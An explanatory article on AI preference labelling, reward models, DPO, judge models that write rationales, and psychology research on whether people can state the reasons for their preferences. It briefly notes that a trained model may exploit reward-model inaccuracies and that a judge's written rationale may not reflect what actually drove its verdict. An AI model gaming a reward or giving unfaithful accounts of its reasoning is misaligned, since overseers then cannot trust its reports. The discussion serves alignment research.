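# Human supervision of AI preference labels with judges that explain their verdicts

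## Preference labels, reward models and judges that give reasons

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Late in training, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can already write fluent text. Developers then use preference labels to push them towards the answers people would choose. At first people supplied the labels. Other language models, acting as judges, now supply many of them, and some of these judges write a reason for each choice. Those reasons might let people supervise labels they did not make.

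*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), which describes a judge that gives reasons, includes a school problem that shows how little a label contains. A rectangular prism has a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base area of 16 square decimetres, and the task is to find its height. Answer 1 puts the numbers into the formula for volume and gets 6. Answer 2 divides 96 by 16 and gets 5. The label records that Answer 1 is better, but not why or by how much.

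### How people give preference labels

Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert gives this as a core reason why preference labels work so well in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An annotator is a person who gives these labels from scratch by reading a prompt with two responses and picking one.

Many interfaces ask annotators how strongly they prefer one answer to another. A common five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers usually reduce the rating to a binary choice before training, so an annotator who thought B worthless and one who leaned slightly towards A leave the same record. The Llama 2 team added a margin for preference strength to its training formula, but Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team removed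 it after seeing diminishing gains.

The label also shows only which of the two responses is better, and both may be wrong. For the prism, a program could produce the label by comparing each answer with the known height. Most requests have no such answer key, so their labels depend on human judgement. Lambert lists several biases in that judgement that can pass from the labels into the finished model, including a liking for long answers, certain formatting and flattery.

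### From labels to a trained model

The classic way to use the labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes three phases. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. They then have it produce pairs of responses, collect labels on the pairs, and fit a second model, the reward model, to the labels. Finally, the fine-tuned model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

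To fit the reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

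Ye and colleagues illustrate the prism case in the published version of *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (2025) with scores of 5 for Answer 1 and 1 for Answer 2. The difference is 4, and $\sigma(4)$ is about 0.982, so the model predicts that annotators would choose Answer 1 about 98% of the time. Scores of 105 and 101 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters.

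Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the labels. With scores of 5 for the chosen answer and 1 for the rejected one, the loss on this pair is 0.018, and the model barely changes. Reversing the scores would raise the loss to 4.018 and produce a large correction.

A model of this kind is a scalar reward model, meaning it gives each response a single number. Lambert describes the standard construction, in which developers attach a small extra layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the whole text into one score.

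In the reinforcement learning phase, the model being trained, written $\pi_\theta$, should earn high scores without moving too far from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily to penalize that difference. Without the penalty, the model being trained could start producing kinds of answers on which the reward model is inaccurate, or settle on a single high-scoring answer.

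A scalar score is hard to check because it doesn't show what produced it. Answer 1 is both correct and longer than the other answer, so a score of 5 might reflect the arithmetic or the length. Ye and colleagues point out that when most of the preferred answers in a data set are long, a scalar model trained on it will probably favour wordy answers. A reader can't tell from the scores of 5 and 1 whether that has happened here.

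### Training directly on the labels

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model, which they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They start from the objective above, which has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

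$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model at all. Let $h(y)$ stand for how far training has raised the log-probability of a response above its value under the reference model, multiplied by $\beta$:

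$$h(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\big].$$

The aim is to make the chosen answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer less likely. At the start the two models are identical, so $h$ is zero for both answers and the implied preference for Answer 1 is 50%. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of Answer 1 and halves that of Answer 2, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes about 0.139 and the implied preference rises to 53%. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, drift is still limited, now through the reference model in the formula.

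DPO also gives each pair a weight, which is larger the more strongly the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model's text could degenerate. With the weight, DPO did as well as or better than the reinforcement learning version at summarising and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Several later open models use DPO, including Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 from the research institute Ai2.

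DPO removes the reward model but depends on the labels as much as RLHF does. If someone has marked Answer 2 as better, the loss pushes the model directly towards the wrong height.

### Why AI labels joined human ones

The most obvious reason to use AI labels is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, a hundred thousand labels cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model. AI labels also arrive immediately, so developers can collect them during training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds that people have trouble evaluating what an AI system does at tasks where it surpasses them, which becomes a stronger reason to use AI labels as models improve.

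The practice goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote a set of principles and had a language model choose which response in each pair fitted them better. They used human labels for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. When crowdworkers compared the resulting models, those trained with AI harmlessness labels did at least as well as those trained with human ones. Anthropic still uses a related method. In *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Azar (2026) reported for Bloomberg that the company uses its January 2026 constitution for the Claude models directly in training, including to rank responses.

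Human labels are still in use. According to Lambert, AI companies regard their human data as a major competitive advantage, and nobody outside those companies knows the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. A tired annotator who clicks on the wrong prism answer makes a random mistake, and such mistakes tend to average out over enough labels. A judge that favors long worked solutions makes the same mistake repeatedly, so collecting more of its labels doesn't correct the error. But because the error is consistent, a person could in principle find and fix it, given some view of how the judge decides.

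### Judges that write their reasons

A generative judge is a language model that compares responses and writes a rationale (its stated reasons) and a verdict (its choice). It can be an ordinary chat model with suitable instructions. Lambert reproduces a well-known set of instructions from MT-Bench, a chatbot test. They tell the model to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to ignore the order and length of the responses, and to write a short explanation before naming the winner or declaring a tie.

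Ye and colleagues ask their judge to compare answers on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and to fill in two fields, one for the rationale and one for the number of the better answer. On the prism problem, the judge picks Answer 1. Its rationale is that Answer 1 gives a complete solution using a basic method and logical reasoning, while Answer 2 contains a calculation error.

The remark about the calculation supports the verdict, and a reader can check in a few seconds that 96 divided by 16 is 6. The praise for Answer 1 adds little support, because Answer 2 uses the same formula and its method is just as sound. A reader could not have learned this from the scores of 5 and 1 alone.

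A scalar model usually scores one response at a time, using the added scoring layer. A generative judge typically takes both responses together and writes its verdict as text, using the word-by-word prediction it learned in its original training. Lambert finds that generative judges tend to score lower than scalar models on reward model benchmarks, although Ye and colleagues report that theirs did at least as well as a scalar model trained on the same labels. If the two kinds of model are about equally accurate, much of the case for a generative judge depends on its rationale being useful.

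The judge's rationale may be worth less than it appears. A rationale is faithful if it states what produced the verdict. But a judge could choose Answer 1 because it is longer and then write a true sentence about the arithmetic, and nobody could tell from this one example that length was the reason.

### Four things to do with a rationale

A reviewer (a person who checks an AI judge's labels) can use the judge's rationale in several ways, which have very different effects on training.

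The lightest use is an audit, which doesn't change any labels by itself. The reviewer reads a sample of labels with their rationales, counts the wrong ones and looks for a pattern. Suppose 14 of 200 sampled verdicts are wrong, and in 10 of those the rationale praises thoroughness. The reviewer would estimate an error rate of 7% and suspect that the judge favors longer responses.

A reviewer can also overturn a verdict. The chosen and rejected responses then swap places in the training data, so DPO trains the model to favor the response the judge had rejected. The rationale may have helped the reviewer decide, but the training data again includes the label without the rationale.

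Correcting a reason is different from correcting a label, because the label may be right while the reason is wrong. If the judge had picked Answer 1 and wrongly stated that Answer 2 uses the wrong formula, the reviewer would keep the label and rewrite the reason. This correction would not change a chatbot trained on the label. It has an effect only if someone trains the judge on its stated reasons, which some developers deliberately avoid. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), for instance, trains the judge only on the output fields that a program can check and leaves the free-form reasoning unsupervised.

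The widest use is to change the judging criteria. Recent judges that work from a rubric, a written list of criteria, make it easier to see how this differs from correcting a reason. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) the judge marks each criterion $k$ as met ($a_k = 1$) or not met ($a_k = 0$), with a separate rationale for each mark, and the score of a response is a weighted average:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

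A made-up rubric for the prism has three criteria: the height is correct (weight 3), the answer states the formula (weight 1), and the answer is brief (weight 1). Answer 1 meets the first two and scores 4/5. Answer 2 meets the last two and scores 2/5. If the judge mistakenly accepts Answer 2's height of 5 as correct, Answer 2 scores 5/5 and wins, and the reviewer can fix the verdict by correcting that one reason. If the rubric had left out correctness, Answer 2 would win by 2/2 to 1/2 and every reason the judge gave would be true, so only changing the rubric could fix the verdict.

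When a single set of criteria serves every prompt, changing it can affect labels that no reviewer has looked at. Such a change is powerful but also contentious, since people who agree on the arithmetic may still disagree about whether brevity should count. Some rubrics partly separate what can be checked from what is a matter of judgment. The judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) applies hard rules to mandatory requirements and principles to graded quality, and it can run code to check mechanical constraints.

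### The proposal

Ye and colleagues (2024) suggest in their closing discussion that rationales could support human supervision. They worry that people will become unable to assess the output of more powerful AI systems easily and reliably, and that using AI to supervise AI may fail if no people are involved. They argue that because humans, or another trusted system, can understand their judge's explanation, "we can spot any possible errors" that it makes. They also argue that because people often struggle to put the reasons for a preference into words, a judge that trains on bare labels and writes its own reasons could work alongside human annotation and make the process more transparent.

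The published version is a little more cautious. Ye and colleagues dropped the words "any possible", and they now expect combining the judge with human annotation to reduce human effort, where before they expected it to provide transparency. In both versions they leave the design of such a pipeline to future work, and they give no procedure for choosing which labels a person should read or for using the person's corrections.

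The claim about spotting errors holds only if the rationale exposes the error and the reader notices it. If the judge had chosen Answer 2 and praised its direct calculation and correct units, a reader who did not do the division might well have agreed.

The claim about supplying reasons has a different weakness. A bare label can be used in training to check whether the judge's verdict was right, but it holds no information about the annotator's reasons. One annotator may have chosen Answer 1 because it gave the correct height and another because its layout was tidy, and the judge would explain both choices with the same sentence about a calculation error. That sentence may give a good reason to prefer Answer 1, but it isn't the second annotator's reason.

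## Why people often cannot say why they prefer something

People have trouble giving reasons for their preferences, which is why some hope a judge could supply those reasons. Psychologists have studied this trouble for half a century, mostly in experiments with stockings, photographs, jam and posters, and they explain it in several ways.

Suppose a woman picks one of two paintings and, when a friend asks why, mentions the colours. Something else may have caused her choice, in which case her answer is a guess. She may judge paintings well but be unable to describe what she notices. She may have had no preference until her friend asked, and formed one while answering. Or she may have liked the painting at once and then looked for a respectable reason. Each explanation probably holds for some choices, and they have different consequences. A guess is poor evidence of what caused the choice. A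 choice she can't explain may still be excellent. A preference she formed while answering might have been different if her friend had worded the question differently.

### Guessing at the cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had affected their choice, almost everyone denied it. The researchers found this effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence choices through the smell of the garments.

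Nisbett and Wilson argued from this and similar results that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. Someone asked for a cause considers which causes would be plausible. A guest who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people has probably consulted a general theory of why people enjoy parties, then checked that the people she most dislikes weren't there.

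People can credit a plausible cause instead of the real one, even when they have seen both. In a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that the swinging cord had helped. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

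A verdict can also produce the reasons people give for it. Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two interviews with the same teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students said the traits had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had made them find the traits irritating.

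If people infer their reasons from general theories, then an outsider who holds the same theories should be able to explain their judgements just as accurately. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job applicant's file in which they varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers judged the applicant and then estimated how much each fact had influenced them. Outsiders who never saw the file estimated how much each fact would influence a reader. For judgements of intelligence, the correlation with the real effects was 0.94 for the readers' estimates and 0.98 for the outsiders'. For liking, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and for sympathy and flexibility it was close to zero. The outsiders' estimates for these three judgements were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation is not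 evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

That standard is useful, but the experiment applies it only to averages. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so nobody knows which facts influenced any individual reader. A reader whose reactions were unusual could have described them correctly and still been counted as wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson also concede that they picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, that other causes may have mattered more than the one they manipulated, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, went further and argued that the data do not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues that lead people to behave as they think a researcher expects.

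One objection to the stockings study is that position may not have been the immediate cause of the choice. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers may look from left to right and hold out for later items. If each pair looks as good as the last and the shopper keeps the most recent one, position matters only because it fixes the order of inspection, and she is not clearly wrong to deny that it influenced her. Newell and Shanks make this objection in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, a critical review from 2014. They argue that tests of awareness should be prompt, sensitive and about the information that actually drove the decision, and that many famous demonstrations do not meet this standard. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds that sceptics have confused a decision process with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection.

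These objections weaken the claim that people cannot observe how they decide, but they do less to support a reason such as a finer weave, because the pairs were identical.

### Skill without words

Nisbett and Wilson's title reverses a remark by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, that "we can know more than we can tell". People can do skilled things without being able to describe what they do, and can tell very similar things apart without being able to say how. Polanyi's best-known example is that we can recognise a familiar face among a thousand others, but usually can't say how we recognise it. Philosophers and psychologists call this tacit knowledge.

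Someone who recognises a friend across a station is nearly always right, even though her description of the friend (brown hair, glasses) would fit hundreds of people there. So being unable to give reasons for a choice isn't evidence that the choice is bad. A better way to test a judgement that someone can't explain is to check whether they make it the same way twice and whether it agrees with an independent standard.

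Asking people to put what they know into words can even interfere with that knowledge. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues cite experiments by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler in which people who had described a face from memory remembered it less well.

### Preferences that the question creates

Hidden causes and tacit skill both suppose that the preference existed before anyone asked about it. Experiments on gambling by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, which began to appear in 1971, make this doubtful for some choices. In one of their pairs, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two are worth almost exactly the same:

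$$0.99 \times 4 - 0.01 \times 1 = 3.95, \qquad 0.33 \times 16 - 0.67 \times 2 = 3.94.$$

Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people to choose between a bet with a good chance of a small win and a long shot at a larger one. They also asked the same people for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. No fixed ranking of the two bets could produce both answers. The usual explanation is that people focus more on the amounts of money when naming a price and more on the odds when choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, and Slovic came to argue that people often construct a preference while answering.

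A constructed preference need not be random. In a study reported in 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had students consider a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, then say how much they would pay for various goods. Students with higher digits would pay more, but nearly all students still valued the better of two wines above the other.

Someone who puts the higher price on the long shot might explain that it could win her $16. That may well be true, but it only explains the price she gave. If Lichtenstein and Slovic had asked her to choose between the two bets instead, she might have picked the other one and explained, just as truthfully, that it hardly ever loses.

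### Verdict first, reasons afterwards

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually make moral judgments by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards, largely to persuade others rather than to find the truth.

Much of the argument's appeal came from interviews that Haidt conducted with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy. In one story they used, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and have no regrets. Most people condemned this and gave reasons such as the risk of pregnancy or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many people dropped the reason but kept the verdict, and some admitted they couldn't explain it. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

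Royzman, Kim and Leeman disputed the interpretation in 2015. They found that many participants did not believe the act in the story would be harmless. These participants had given their real reason at the start and still held it, even if they had stopped arguing with the interviewer. Once Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone who still had such a reason, almost nobody fitted the description of dumbfounding. McHugh and colleagues looked for the effect in both interviews and computer tasks, and reported in 2017 that some people do maintain a verdict while admitting they have no reason for it. The phenomenon therefore seems real, but the original interviews probably overstated how common it is, because people who stopped arguing could still have reasons.

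### Swapping the choice

The stockings study could show that a group of people had left out a cause, but not that any one shopper had given a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test this in individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

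People noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Including swaps that people said afterwards they had suspected, the figure was at most 26%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed somewhat more often than those with two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference overall. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness, meaning that people fail to notice they are explaining a choice they did not make.

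Some of the explanations still fitted the original choice, such as praise for a smile from someone now holding a picture of a solemn face. Others could apply only to the wrong face, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman said that he liked her dark hair. This is confabulation, which means sincerely giving reasons that did not cause one's choice. *Stranger than Fiction* cites a similar definition, in which the person lacks the true answer, gives an answer anyway instead of saying "I don't know", and does not intend to deceive.

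Independent raters compared the explanations for swapped and unswapped faces and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. A confident and detailed explanation may therefore be false, and a reader could not have picked out the false ones by those qualities. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, that people usually confabulate their reasons even when nothing has been swapped, but the ratings can't establish this.

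Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. As each person turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a lightly glued slip of paper came away and exposed new wording that reversed the meaning of two statements, so the person's original ratings now appeared beside the opposite views.

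People noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues straight away. Of all participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The missed reversals changed people's positions by 4.4 points on average. People missed reversals of strong opinions too, including 31% of those where they had originally chosen 1 or 9.

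Hall and colleagues think this result is a problem for theories like Haidt's. If a gut feeling had produced the original rating, the reversed statement should have felt wrong. But people also had some reason to accept the reversed statement, because it looked like a record of their own opinion. Each of them saw a rating in their own handwriting beside it, and the experimenter summarised the reversed opinion aloud ("so you do agree that...") before they explained it.

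A more basic doubt is that people may notice a swap and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer. The program swapped the chosen photograph in 8 of 30 trials. The researchers measured participants' pupils, which tend to widen with surprise, and afterwards told them about the swaps and asked them which trials had been affected.

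People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time but correctly identified 84% later, with few false alarms. The gap was widest for the first swap. Only 10 people objected to it at the time, but 31 identified it later. Ten people never objected to any swap, and nine of them said they had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. People's pupils widened after a swap whether or not they objected.

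The result was weaker for faces, the material of the original study. In a second experiment, 23 participants let 68 swapped faces pass without comment and later identified only 20 of them. Their pupils widened even after swaps they never reported, which suggests that something registered as unexpected but doesn't establish that they knew what had changed.

The share of swaps that people report at once varies a great deal between experiments:

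| Study | What people judged | People | Swaps reported at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces, in person | 120 | 13% |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral principles, on paper | 81 | 34% |
| Hall and colleagues | Current moral issues, on paper | 79 | 49% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs, on screen | 41 | 56% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces, on screen | 23 | 60% |

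The number of swaps probably explains part of the difference. Grassi and colleagues used eight swaps per person, and people objected more often as the session went on.

People can also report more about a choice when an interviewer guides them than when they are asked a quick "why?" Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, repeated the face experiment but, for some choices, had an expert help people describe how they had chosen. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps. They may have gained real access to their decision, or the description may have fixed the chosen face in their memory.

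So the early experiments probably exaggerated how much people fail to notice. They are still grounds for caution about stated reasons, because in the photograph experiment eight of the ten people who never objected said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. If they knew it was the wrong picture, they were not confabulating, but that did not make their reasons any more accurate. Researchers have since tried similar swaps on people who label AI responses.

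### How giving reasons changes the preference

In all these experiments people chose first and explained afterwards. When they have to analyse their reasons before choosing, the choice itself can change.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to judge brands of strawberry jam and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the control group's.

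Wilson and Schooler suggest two causes. Analysing reasons can lead people to base their choice on poor criteria. Going through every attribute can also make all their judgements more moderate, so that they distinguish less between the options. This second effect is a possible drawback of any procedure that has people score a long list of criteria.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that disagreeing with an expert about jam is not obviously a mistake, so their 1993 experiment used people's own later satisfaction as the standard. They showed 43 women students two art posters (a Monet and a Van Gogh) and three humorous posters, mostly of cats with captions. About half of the students wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and privately picked one to take home.

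In the control group, 20 of 21 students (95%) took an art poster, compared with 14 of 22 (64%) in the group that had given reasons. The experimenters telephoned about three and a half weeks later and asked, among other things, whether the poster was on the wall and how much the student liked it now. On a combined scale with an average of zero, the control group scored 0.26 and the reasons group −0.26, a difference of about half a standard deviation on the underlying measures.

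Wilson and colleagues think that the good points of a humorous cat poster are easier to put into words than those of a Monet. Students who gave reasons listed an average of 1.95 things they liked and 0.92 they disliked about each humorous poster, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each art poster, although the control group strongly preferred the art. The students then seem to have adopted the attitude their reasons implied, since the liking expressed in those reasons correlated 0.93 with the ratings they gave next. Their usual taste returned once they had the poster at home and nobody was asking for reasons.

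The evidence that giving reasons changed students' choices is firmer than the explanation for their later disappointment. That explanation predicts that the regret should fall on students who chose a humorous poster because they had been asked for reasons. They were the least satisfied, at −0.45, but only six of them were in the follow-up. The 14 students who gave reasons and still chose an art poster were also less satisfied than control students who chose one, at −0.10 against 0.23, and the theory doesn't explain why.

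Analysing reasons does not always do harm. Wilson and colleagues expect it to have little effect for an object like a can opener, because the few reasons that come to mind are probably the real ones. Students who had taken more art courses also seemed less affected by analysing their reasons, though the samples were small and the statistical support was mixed. The researchers also cite earlier work in which focusing on feelings, without trying to explain them, did not disrupt people's attitudes in the same way.

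### Evidence that people often do know

The most direct challenge to Nisbett and Wilson is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people in all. In the main task, each participant made 100 choices between two options, each described in a table of nine attributes. The options were rental homes in two studies and films in a third. Participants then reported how much each attribute had counted and which of several strategies they had used, such as relying on a single decisive attribute.

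To check these reports, the researchers recovered each person's actual weights from the choices. In the simplest model the value of an option is a weighted sum,

$$V(\text{option}) = \sum_{k=1}^{9} w_k\, v_k,$$

where $v_k$ is how the option scores on attribute $k$ and $w_k$ is how much the person cares about it. Someone who gives up a good kitchen again and again for a larger home must have a higher weight on size. The researchers also fitted versions of the model for people who take shortcuts. Many earlier studies had assumed that everyone uses the full weighted sum, but Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did. A person who correctly reported a shortcut could therefore have looked ignorant in the older work.

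The average correlations between a person's reported and recovered weights were 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. Participants were worse at naming their strategy. Between 35% and 47% got it completely right, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues then applied the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They showed each decider's choices to an outside observer and paid the observer for accuracy in working out the decider's weights and strategy. The observers did fairly well, but the deciders did better, even though they were not paid for accuracy. The deciders' average correlations were 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. The average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

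The advantage over observers may come from experience rather than introspection. For example, a decider might already know that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they don't rule it out.

Their task also made self-knowledge easier, because it named every attribute and the instructions told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. In the two studies of homes, about half the participants relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Those participants don't explain the result, since the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. The bigger limitation is that participants were asked only which of nine listed attributes had mattered to them. Nobody asked whether they had also favoured the option on the right,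 the kind of influence examined in the stockings study. Participants could therefore report accurately on the listed attributes and still be unaware of other influences on their choices.

By the time of *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), Wilson had given up the strongest version of the 1977 claim. He still held that much judgement happens outside awareness and that people make up reasons for the results. But he accepted that when conscious thought causes a response, people do have privileged access to its causes, and that the 1977 argument was wrong about such cases.

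### When stated reasons are likely to be true

Both sides of the dispute would trust roughly the same kinds of stated reasons. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people report a cause correctly when they noticed it, it is a plausible cause of the judgement, and few other plausible causes are present to mislead them. For example, a man who has just been hit by a stranger knows why he dislikes the stranger. Morris and colleagues found that people's reports had good accuracy when they chose by a few named attributes and reported on them soon afterwards.

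Training also helps people explain their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson expected university admissions officers and car mechanics to describe their criteria reasonably well, because they have learned explicit rules and get feedback on whether they follow them. Nisbett and Wilson did not count this as introspection, since these people may only be reciting the rules. For many practical purposes, the distinction matters little if people do judge by the rules they recite.

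The reasons people give for a preference are least trustworthy when the real influence doesn't look like a reason. Nisbett and Wilson's examples are the order and position of the options, contrast with whatever the person saw just before, and the surroundings in which the person judges. People also overlook the effects of things that are missing, and of manner and tone, for which they have few words. Delay makes their explanations less reliable, because they may forget the real influence and give a stock explanation instead.

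A person's confidence is a poor guide to which case applies. Morris and colleagues found that people who called themselves introspective reported their choices no more accurately than others. In the survey of moral opinions, people who said they held strong moral views were no more likely to notice the reversals.

In the prism problem, someone who prefers Answer 1 because they divided 96 by 16 and got 6 can immediately give that calculation as their reason. But someone swayed by the length of Answer 1, or by its place on the screen, may well cite the calculation too, because it is the most plausible reason available.

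## Collecting preferences and reasons from annotators

Besides asking which response is better, developers can ask annotators how much better it is and why, or show them the same pair again later to see whether the answer changes. Every extra question takes time, and people often can't explain their choices well, so developers need to know how useful the answers are.

### What a detailed form collects

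NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more demanding procedures. More than 6,400 annotators labelled about 40,000 pairs of responses, mostly to prompts from real users. Three to five people judged each pair independently. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, and coding questions to people who had worked as software engineers.

Annotators first rate each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and tick boxes for specific faults, such as "contains incorrect information" or "contains repetitions". They then choose one of six options, from Response 1 being much better to Response 2 being much better. They can't record a tie, but they can mark both responses as invalid. Finally, they write 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each response and 10 to 50 words on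 the choice between them. They may use a search engine to check facts, but not a language model.

NVIDIA then keeps the three scores for each pair that agree most and rounds their average to get the final label. For example, if four annotators score a pair −2, −1, −1 and 3, where negative numbers favour Response 1, NVIDIA discards the 3 and rounds the average of the rest to −1, which means Response 1 is slightly better. If even the three closest scores are more than 2 points apart, NVIDIA drops the pair.

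This filtering produces much of the agreement in the finished data set. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), from an earlier NVIDIA project with the same kind of filter, reports agreement of 0.489 for the raw scores and 0.843 after filtering, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The filter removes careless labels, but it can also remove the label of the one careful annotator. If three people preferred Answer 2 to the prism problem for its neat layout, and a fourth did the division and disagreed, the filter would throw away the only correct label.

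### When the same person answers twice

Agreement between annotators doesn't show that any of them would give the same answer again. In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that many annotations don't reflect a settled preference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion a non-attitude.

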